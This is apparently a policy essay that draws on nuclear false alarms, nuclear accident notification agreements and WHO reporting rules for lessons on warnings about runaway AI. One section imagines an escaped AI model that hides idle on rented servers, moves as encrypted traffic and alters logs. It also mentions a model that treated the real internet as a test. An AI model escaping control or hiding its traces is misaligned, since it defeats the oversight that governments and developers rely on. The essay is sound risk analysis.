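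The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began with errors inside NORAD's own computer system. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that such errors happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Four are publicly known from these 18 months, and two led to a threat assessment conference, compared with about one in 70 of the possible threats that sensors picked up. The numbers are small, but the staff seem to have been much better at dismissing an odd sensor reading, which they did all the time, than an error in the equipment they used to evaluate the readings.

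There were more routine conferences in the first half of 1980 than in all of 1979. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis for the US Navy's postgraduate school, attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Marsh criticises earlier researchers who had counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and predicted accidental war from the trend. Any future count of AI warnings will need to avoid the same mistake.

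### The Moon and a simulated attack

On 5 October 1960, the new warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles. NORAD went to its maximum alert level before officials realized the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, far longer than one from a missile. The computer apparently matched the Moon's echo with a more recent pulse, which made the object seem much too close.

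Warning satellites were still about a decade away, so NORAD had no infrared data to compare with the radar data. In the version usually told, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on North America seem unlikely.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because its data came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. Engineers were using the software to test NORAD's computers, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The Archive says it is a distortion to blame a technician for loading a training tape by mistake, although the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False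 Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that popular explanation.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote Carter an account of the alarm, which Odom passed to Brzezinski (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was fake, but within a minute officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit a mass attack. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes according to Brown, or eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In that time, ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him.

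Accounts also differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. He wrote within two weeks of the event, but he had an interest in reassuring the President.

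The best-known story about this alarm comes from Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. He recalled Brzezinski saying that Odom called him at 3 a.m. to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches. The story is second-hand, and the hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m., at least as well as it fits this one.

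### A 46-cent chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages began to fail, randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, records the first sign of trouble on 28 May, when thousands of missiles appeared on two posts' displays for about six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react.

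On 3 June SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the number soon rose to 200. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no sign of an attack because their own display received its data by another route. In under two minutes SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Ten minutes later false missiles began to appear on displays at the Pentagon too, including 220 land-based missiles shown as having already hit.

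Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and the data differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the standing procedures, such a conference also triggered protective measures, so Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack.

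The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, longer than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the command centres had recognised the data as false within two or three minutes. Standing everyone down therefore took about ten times as long as recognising the mistake.

NORAD installed a program to block any repeat and put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false warnings returned, the program failed to block them, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), counts this alert as a fifth threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that it stayed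 below that level. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could no longer make the suspect chip fail, so some doubt remained about the diagnosis.

### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came at a far more dangerous time. Two years earlier Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told his officers in a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) that their main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. An order like that lowers the threshold for raising an alarm. By 1983 Andropov led the country, Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, these missiles could reach the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, while Soviet planners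 had been counting on 15 to 30 minutes of warning. A secret American review later concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of Moscow for a new network of warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system and that the ground radars showed nothing. The radar evidence was weak at first, since the radars could not have detected missiles until some minutes after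 launch. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had misidentified as rocket flames.

Most of this rests on Petrov's recollections in interviews from the 1990s onwards. There is no public Soviet equivalent of Brown's memoranda to check his account against. In some interviews Petrov said he reasoned that the alarm was false, and in others he said he went on a gut feeling and put the odds at about fifty-fifty.

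People disagree most about how much depended on Petrov. He had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that nobody could have decided to retaliate on data from a single system. If that is right, the radars would have exposed the mistake whatever he reported, but with only minutes left, and the leaders waiting for the answer already feared a surprise attack. The evidence is not enough to support the popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. He did refuse to endorse an alarm that his equipment rated as reliable, when his superiors might well have believed it.

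### How the officers knew

The warning system's designers intended the radars to confirm or refute satellite detections. In November 1979 and June 1980, neither kind of sensor had detected anything, and the attack appeared only in NORAD's processed data. SAC and the Pentagon could tell because some sensors also sent data to them directly. If all the data had reached them through NORAD's faulty equipment, having two kinds of sensor would not have helped.

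The sensors had detected no missiles, which was also strong evidence against an attack. The duty officers knew the equipment was working, and satellites and radars could hardly both have missed hundreds of missiles.

Political context helped too, but it is a less dependable safeguard. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' account of the 1979 alarm, officers were sceptical from the start because tension between the superpowers was low. In a crisis, judging an alarm by the level of tension would make officers more inclined to believe a false one. Petrov asked whether an attack with five missiles made military sense. That question is more useful under pressure because it tests what the alarm shows and doesn't depend on good relations.

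It was also less risky for the officers to doubt an alarm because the first response to it was reversible. SAC had kept armed bombers in the air during the 1950s and 1960s. Better warning allowed it to keep them on the ground, but only if the crews prepared to take off at any sign of attack, however unlikely. Brown therefore presented the occasional false start as a consequence of a calmer routine, and Hart and Goldwater called starting the engines a prudent step. Even so, SAC raised the threshold for this response after the June alarms. The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) sets out a new rule under which SAC would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors. There would be fewer needless alerts, but the bombers would lose a little time in a real attack.

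NORAD made other repairs after each failure. It changed its line checks so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added a display that showed its staff what they were sending to the other posts. It also built a $16 million test centre so that nobody would run simulations on the live system again. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but the request was refused for lack of funds.

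### The argument over luck

Brown found the November alarm reassuring overall because people had caught the error before it could spread. Hart and Goldwater similarly wrote of June 1980 that "the total system worked properly" because the human part had corrected the electronic part. The record largely supports them, since no alarm in 1979 or 1980 reached a missile attack conference and officers noticed the errors within minutes.

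But some officials were dissatisfied. After three false alarms in two weeks, Brown told Carter that they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. Charles Bowsher, the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events were still occurring.

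Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the officials took too much comfort from the outcome. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his case, the false alarms could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or more tense relations. He regards such failures as "normal accidents", which complex systems will occasionally produce whatever their managers do. He also argues that blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician let officials avoid asking why the system was so fragile.

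The coincidence that Sagan describes was unlikely but plausible. The real Soviet launches that caused alarm in March 1980 came only 80 days before the chip failed on 3 June. At the rates of 1979 and 1980, a computer error would have overlapped with a possibly threatening detection about once a century if the two were unrelated. They might have been related in a crisis, because both sides would have been moving forces and working their equipment harder. If the two had overlapped, the sensors would have appeared to confirm the computer's false warning.

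His criticism of the repairs also has some merit. In March 1980 NORAD's commander told the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would keep the November failure from happening again. The safeguards may well have done that, but a different part of the system failed within three months.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, was more worried about what a false alarm might lead to. In the late 1970s American planners adopted the option of launching missiles while an attack was still under way. Blair argued that this weakened an older safeguard, waiting for confirmation that the attack was real. He was also uneasy about Perimeter, a Soviet system that under certain conditions could let a few people in a bunker launch a largely automatic retaliation.

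Their disagreement with Brown is partly about which alarms count as evidence. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that trained officers could reject bad data in peacetime, when they had several independent ways to check it. These alarms are much weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis, and Petrov's case is too poorly documented to provide better evidence. A false alarm is also more dangerous when the response to it is faster and harder to reverse. Marsh modeled the decision process and found accidental war fairly unlikely under a policy of launching under attack, but significantly more likely if the United States adopted launch on warning.

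There is also no evidence about the opposite error, dismissing a real attack as a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after the officers decided on 3 June that the data were false, and wondered whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of bad data.

### A runaway AI system has no flight time

If no missile has landed about half an hour after an alarm, there was no attack. But an escaped copy of an AI model could sit idle on a rented server for weeks, so a quiet month would prove little, and governments could accumulate alarms that nobody can resolve. If the copy spreads slowly, officials will have days to check the evidence, where NORAD had minutes, though they may not know at the start how long they have.

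No AI monitor has coverage comparable to that of the missile-warning satellites. NORAD could treat a lack of detections as good evidence that no large attack was under way, because any such attack had to produce heat and then cross the sky. A runaway AI agent can move as ordinary encrypted traffic through data centres that no government is watching, and it might alter the logs that would reveal it. Its activity may still leave traces, such as network records and bills for computing time. If the government receiving a warning could get some of these directly from the data centre, it would have something like SAC's direct line to the sensors.

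AI testing has produced almost the same confusion between tests and reality, but in reverse. In 1979 NORAD's computers presented a simulation as a real attack, whereas Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation. In both cases the testers had not properly separated the test from the real world. The chip failure suggests a simpler precaution, which is to make test messages on the planned US–China incident channel look nothing like warnings.

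Political context will be less useful for judging warnings about runaway AI. It made sense to ask why Moscow would attack when there was no crisis, because someone would have had to decide to attack. A runaway system can escape even when relations between governments are good. Good relations might help a government judge whether an intrusion was deliberate, but they are not evidence that the intrusion isn't happening.

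The officers' experience may be the hardest thing to reproduce. NORAD's staff conferred about ambiguous signals about seven times a day, and Petrov had a clear idea of what an American first strike should look like. People answering an AI incident line might hear nothing for months, and nobody yet knows what a typical runaway system looks like in its first hour. Frequent low-level notices, even if almost all were harmless, would at least give the people at both ends some practice in telling an ordinary fault from a strange one.

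## How have nuclear powers warned each other of accidents and launches?

Washington and Moscow have a channel for frequent, low-level notices. Since 1988 they have sent each other tens of thousands of routine messages about missile launches and weapons, but only a handful of publicly known emergency messages. Routine notices have been more dependable than emergency ones, probably because the sender knows about the event in advance and loses little by announcing it. After accidents, governments have sometimes stayed silent for days, and one timely notice never reached the people who needed it.

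### The hotline and the accidents agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The hotline linked the two capitals by teleprinter, so that leaders would have a written text to translate and think about. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the United States thought the line should generally be kept for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Each government was responsible for the arrangements at its own end, but the agreement did not require either to send a message in any particular event.

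Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, since Soviet forces could see the flights and might misread them.

The 1971 *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State) added duties to notify. Each side must immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or if its warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference. Both duties apply only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline, and the agreement has no end date.

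The sender decides whether an incident created a risk of war and therefore requires notice. An official who has just learned that an alarm was false can conclude that it created no such risk. In November 1979, after the press reported that a simulated attack had appeared on NORAD's screens, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain. This suggests that nobody in Washington had thought the incident required notice.

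The agreement also lets either side ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident, so a government that has seen something odd can ask about it without accusing anyone. No similar provision appears in the public announcements of the US–China incident channel.

### Thousands of launch notices

A missile test can look like the start of an attack. The 1971 agreement required advance notice only of launches that would go beyond the sender's territory toward the other side. In 1988 the two governments extended the duty to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Their *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, published by the U.S. Department of State, requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and landing area. A notice is valid for four days, and the sender doesn't have to report a cancellation or delay within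 that period.

This trigger requires almost no judgement, because a government knows whether it plans to launch a missile. The agreement also lets the sender be vague about details it wants to protect. For a submarine launch, the notice can name a launch area as large as a quarter of an ocean, and the sender chooses the size of the impact area.

The Russian commentator Igor Korotchenko told TASS, Russia's state news agency, that such notices let warning crews assess a launch beforehand and simply track it. He was speaking of a later treaty, New START, but the 1988 notices serve the same purpose. A notice makes an innocent explanation much more probable before the radar data arrive. But an attacker could send a notice too, so the crews still need to check that the missile's path is consistent with it.

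The notices travel through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner promoted the idea in 1983, and their working group imagined offices that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss nuclear doctrine. Reagan's government and the Soviet Union agreed on a much narrower version in 1987. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centers to nuclear matters. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Their staff contact each other every two hours to test the line, translate each message at once and pass it to the relevant agencies. Because the two sides have agreed on the formats in advance, no senior official has to approve each notice.

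Gottemoeller and Zhukov report the American center's message counts for 2017 to 2022, which cover Russia and the center's other partners. Of about 33,000 messages, only 76, or about one in 440, were "service and miscellaneous", the category that presumably includes any unscheduled warning. Some of those 76 concerned maintenance.

The best-known unscheduled message went out on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell Moscow about the alert and say that it was "not directed at Russia". Nobody had to find a telephone number or persuade the Russians that the message was authentic. The American center has also carried warnings about cyber incidents, and in 2020 it used a European notification arrangement for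 the first time, to report the SolarWinds hack.

Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, has some stake in such arrangements. She and Zhukov argue that the centers have reduced the risk of miscalculation, but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. The counts do show that the line works and that somebody answers it, which can't be shown for most crisis lines.

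### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It flew much higher than earlier rockets from the site. The crew of a Russian warning radar saw what looked like a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Petrov had found five missiles too few for a first strike, but a single missile was harder to dismiss because Russian planners feared that one warhead exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before the main attack.

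The Norwegians had sent a notice weeks earlier by the usual procedure. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, it reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown. The radar crew therefore knew of no innocent explanation, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes the officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near the Arctic islands of Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal linking him to the military command, for the first time.

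Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls, and say that Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Sceptics, including the physicist Pavel Podvig, think that popular accounts exaggerate the danger. No public Russian document shows that the forces changed their alert level, and Russian satellites watching the American missile fields had detected no launches. Yeltsin was also facing heavy criticism over the war in Chechnya and had a reason to appear firmly in command. The sequence of events is uncertain too, since Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the leaders as considering whether to activate the briefcases, while Yeltsin said that he had used his.

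The evidence that the notice was not delivered is much stronger than the evidence that there was a danger of war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction center would have arrived. That is plausible, because the center belongs to the defence ministry, but somebody there would still have had to tell the radar crew. The 1988 agreement did not apply, since it covers only American and Russian strategic missiles.

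An AI warning could fail in the same way. An American call about an escaped model might reach China's commerce ministry within a minute, but it would not help until someone told the company running the servers.

### Sixty-eight hours after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The authorities began evacuating the neighbouring town of Pripyat about 36 hours later, but told no foreign government. On Monday morning, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 km away. The managers suspected a leak from their own plant and evacuated most of the staff. Then other Swedish monitoring stations also reported high readings, and the wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union.

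Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials that afternoon whether there had been an accident, and the officials said they knew of none. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a few sentences saying that an accident had damaged one of the reactors. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May.

The delay mattered abroad because iodine tablets, which keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland, work best just before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland detected the fallout itself on Monday and began handing out iodine on Tuesday evening, eventually treating more than ten million children. A warning on Saturday would have given it about two more days to prepare.

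Bad information explains part of the silence. The plant's director had reported radiation levels far below the real ones, partly because the available instruments could not measure any higher. But by Saturday evening a government commission was in Pripyat and could see that the reactor was wrecked, so ignorance doesn't explain the silence on Sunday and Monday. The Soviet Union also had no treaty duty to tell anyone. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had issued guidelines on reporting such accidents, but they were voluntary.

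Moscow behaved differently that October, when an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 near Bermuda. Within about a day, Gorbachev told Reagan about the accident and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. Candour was also in Gorbachev's interest, because the American navy would soon have found the submarine anyway and he was due to meet Reagan in Iceland a week later.

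### Which releases count?

Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of Chernobyl, and it took effect in October 1986. A state must notify other countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply further details, such as the likely cause, the weather and the expected spread. Every member must also name a contact point available at all hours.

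The duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Because of the words "likely" and "may", a government can't wait until it is certain. But the Convention doesn't define how much radiation is significant, and the state where the accident happened makes the first judgement. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

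Big accidents at civilian power plants have caused the least trouble. Japan reported to the IAEA on the day the tsunami struck Fukushima in March 2011. Smaller or more secret events have exposed the vagueness. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state has accepted responsibility. The levels in the rest of Europe were harmless, so even if Russia had known about a leak, it could have argued that the leak was not significant for any other country.

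In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Whether the Convention applied depended on what the device was, which only Russia knew, and on how much radioactive material might have crossed a border, about which Russia had the best information.

The European Union's trigger for warnings is easier to check. Under a 1987 decision, a member state must notify the others when it decides on widespread measures to protect its own public from radiation. Officials don't have to estimate how serious an accident is for another country, and an order to evacuate a town is hard to hide. But a government that is slow to protect its own people will also be slow to warn its neighbours.

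States can also send a warning when the rules don't require one. In June 2008 Slovenia alerted the rest of the EU to a coolant leak at its Krško plant, although nothing had escaped from the plant and the public needed no protection. The European Commission publicised the alert, which worried people across the continent for an evening. Austria complained that the first message had described the event as an exercise. The warning was close to a false alarm because the leak didn't endanger other countries, but the Slovenian officials' error did less harm than failing to warn of a real danger would have.

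### Calls that nobody made or answered

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and landed more than 100 km inside the country without killing anyone. The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to warn it, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. The countries' notification agreements cover ballistic missile tests and accidents with nuclear weapons, so they didn't apply to an unarmed cruise missile. However, the Pakistani officers watching it on radar couldn't have known that it was unarmed.

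At other times one side has called and the other has refused to talk. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said this was because the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. The equipment worked, as it apparently had during the crises of 1999 and 2001. Chinese officials have also worried that a dependable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

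Frequent testing quickly reveals when the other side has stopped answering a hotline, though it doesn't prevent this. North and South Korea used to make daily check calls on their liaison lines, so when the North stopped answering in April 2023, the South knew within hours. If a line carries no routine traffic, the caller may discover during an emergency that nobody will pick up.

The most ambitious plan was the Joint Data Exchange Center, which Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to open in Moscow. American and Russian officers would sit together and share launch data from both countries' warning systems, so that neither side had to rely only on the other's word. The presidents had reason to think it would work, because officers from both countries had run a temporary centre in Colorado for about three weeks over the previous New Year, when governments feared that computers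 would mishandle the date. The Moscow centre never opened. Negotiators got stuck on taxes and liability for accidents during construction, and then relations deteriorated. The two governments could probably have settled those disputes if either president had cared enough.

### Which arrangements still work in late 2026?

New START, which limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, accounted for nearly two in five of the messages the American center handled between 2017 and 2022. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, among other complaints, and the United States kept sending notices by itself until June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia takes the position in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Note verbale dated 16 February 2026* (2026) that neither side has any remaining obligations under the treaty.

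The 1988 launch agreement survived because it is separate, has no end date and requires 12 months' written notice to leave. nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were still carrying it out in August. The Russian foreign ministry said that month that it and the United States notify each other of launches, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The agreement has so far survived the war in Ukraine, which is the best evidence that a narrow, routine duty can survive very bad relations. The hotline, the 1971 agreement and the 1986 Convention also remain in place. In November 2024, however, the Kremlin said that a secure link between the two presidents existed but was not in use.

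China has no comparable agreement with the United States. Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* reports that a Chinese submarine launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile towards the Pacific on 6 July 2026. China told several countries beforehand, but the State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours before the launch and contained too few details. In the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), the United States and 40 other governments then called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political" and said that his country's notices had been voluntary.

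China does exchange launch notices with Russia under a bilateral agreement, so it evidently has the staff and procedures. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that part of the difficulty is that the Chinese government isn't used to routine messages that senior officials don't constantly oversee. If they are right, an AI incident channel that needs high-level approval for every notice could be too slow for a fast-moving agent.

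The leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Washington and Beijing had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China chose not to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

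## How do pandemic alert rules decide when a country must report?

A country must report a disease event to the World Health Organization (WHO) if the disease is on a short list, or if officials answer yes to any two of four questions about the event. These rules are in the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that binds almost every state. The IHR set the questions a country must answer, whereas the nuclear agreements mostly leave the reporting country to judge whether an accident matters abroad. The IHR also let WHO make enquiries if a country doesn't report. In tests, the four questions caught most serious outbreaks but also raised many false alarms. Declaring a global emergency is a separate decision with a higher threshold, and critics have accused WHO of declaring one too readily in 2009 and too late in 2014.

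### SARS and the old list

The first International Health Regulations (IHR) covered six diseases in 1969, and by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Governments knew exactly what they had to report, but the list could not include a disease nobody had seen before.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. WHO's Beijing office heard rumours of it on 10 February 2003 and asked the Chinese government, which reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who took the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS eventually infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 of them. China had broken no treaty duty by staying silent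 for three months, and WHO had no treaty power to act on the rumours.

In 2005, WHO's member states adopted a revised treaty that extended the duty to report from a few named diseases to any event that might become an international emergency. The treaty took effect in June 2007.

### The four questions

Annex 2 of the IHR contains the reporting test. The current version is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), the resolution with which member states last changed the treaty. A government must always report a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events of possible international concern, officials have to ask:

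1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. For some dangerous diseases, such as cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always go through the questions. The flowchart in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the 2024 amendments extended this requirement to any cluster of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause". That describes both SARS and the first cases of COVID-19. The older text already covered unknown causes, so the new words mainly make it harder to argue that officials can skip the questions for a strange pneumonia.

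Because any two yes answers are enough, a country may have to report an event before it has done much harm. An unusual infection that is likely to cross a border qualifies even if nobody has died. To answer the fourth question, officials must predict how other governments will react, so a harmless event could become notifiable partly because foreigners might overreact to it.

National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours to notify WHO, so WHO may hear about an outbreak up to three days after they do. Local staff must immediately pass on what they know, but deadlines can't ensure that a doctor notices when several patients have the same new disease.

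Suppose a hospital near a border admits eleven people with severe pneumonia in nine days. Four die, including a nurse. The laboratory rules out influenza, SARS and COVID-19 but can't identify the cause. The provincial health office calls the ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday.

None of the named diseases fits, but this is a cluster of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, so the ministry has to ask the four questions. The impact is serious, because more than a third of the patients have died and Annex 2 lists cases among health staff as a sign of high impact. The event is also unusual, because the laboratory can't identify the cause. Two yes answers are enough, so the ministry doesn't need to find out whether anyone has carried the disease across the border. It must finish its assessment by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and notify WHO within the next 24 hours.

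Now suppose that it is midwinter, nobody has died, no laboratory has tested the patients, and one of them is a lorry driver who crossed the border last week. An official could reasonably decide that eleven cases of winter pneumonia are neither serious nor unusual, and answer yes only to the question about spread. The ministry would then have no duty to notify WHO. A more cautious official might also call the cluster unusual, which would oblige the ministry to notify. The IHR have a lighter option for such cases, in which the government keeps WHO informed in confidence and consults it about what to do. The 2024 amendments changed this from something a government "may" do to something it "should" do.

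### Acting on rumours

WHO has long said that it first hears of most outbreaks unofficially, for example from news reports or doctors. Under the revised IHR, WHO can assess such a report and ask the government concerned whether it is true. The government has 24 hours to reply and supply whatever information it has. If the government refuses WHO's help in assessing a large risk, WHO should tell other states what it knows.

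The treaty calls the government's answer "verification", but relying on that answer is weaker than checking an alarm against further evidence, because it comes from the government under suspicion. WHO can compare the answer with other reports, but it can't send inspectors without the government's permission.

WHO used these powers at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and a similar report had appeared on ProMED, an online service that circulates news of outbreaks. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and China answered on 3 January, missing the 24-hour deadline. Even so, WHO learned of the outbreak within about a month of the first known cases, compared with three months for SARS. Faster internet reporting probably accounts for much of the improvement, but in 2003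 WHO had no treaty right to demand an answer.

Other countries have a duty to report too. If a traveller brings a dangerous disease into a country, that country's government should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Bessent's description of the US–China incident channel, in which each government warns about "its models", includes no equivalent duty.

Early notices are also confidential. WHO can use them to assess the risk and offer help, but it generally can't pass them to other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that the country can't contain the disease. Confidentiality makes it less risky to report a doubtful event, since foreign governments sometimes respond to honest reports with travel bans. But it also means neighbouring countries may not hear of a real danger until WHO is fairly sure of it.

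### Do officials give the same answers?

In 2009 Haustein and colleagues sent descriptions of ten invented outbreaks to all 193 national offices that handle IHR notices and asked which ones they would report. About three-quarters replied. On the six outbreaks that most of them considered notifiable, a median of 80% agreed. They were split almost evenly on the other four, with a median agreement of 55%.

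An expert panel had judged the same outbreaks and considered five of them notifiable. For those five, a median of 82% of officials would have sent a notice. Nearly one in five would therefore have missed a typical notifiable event, even though they were answering a questionnaire and had nothing to lose by reporting.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past events. An investigator answered the questions using only the information available when each event occurred. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

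| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator would have notified WHO | 44 | 80 |
| Investigator would not have notified WHO | 2 | 49 |

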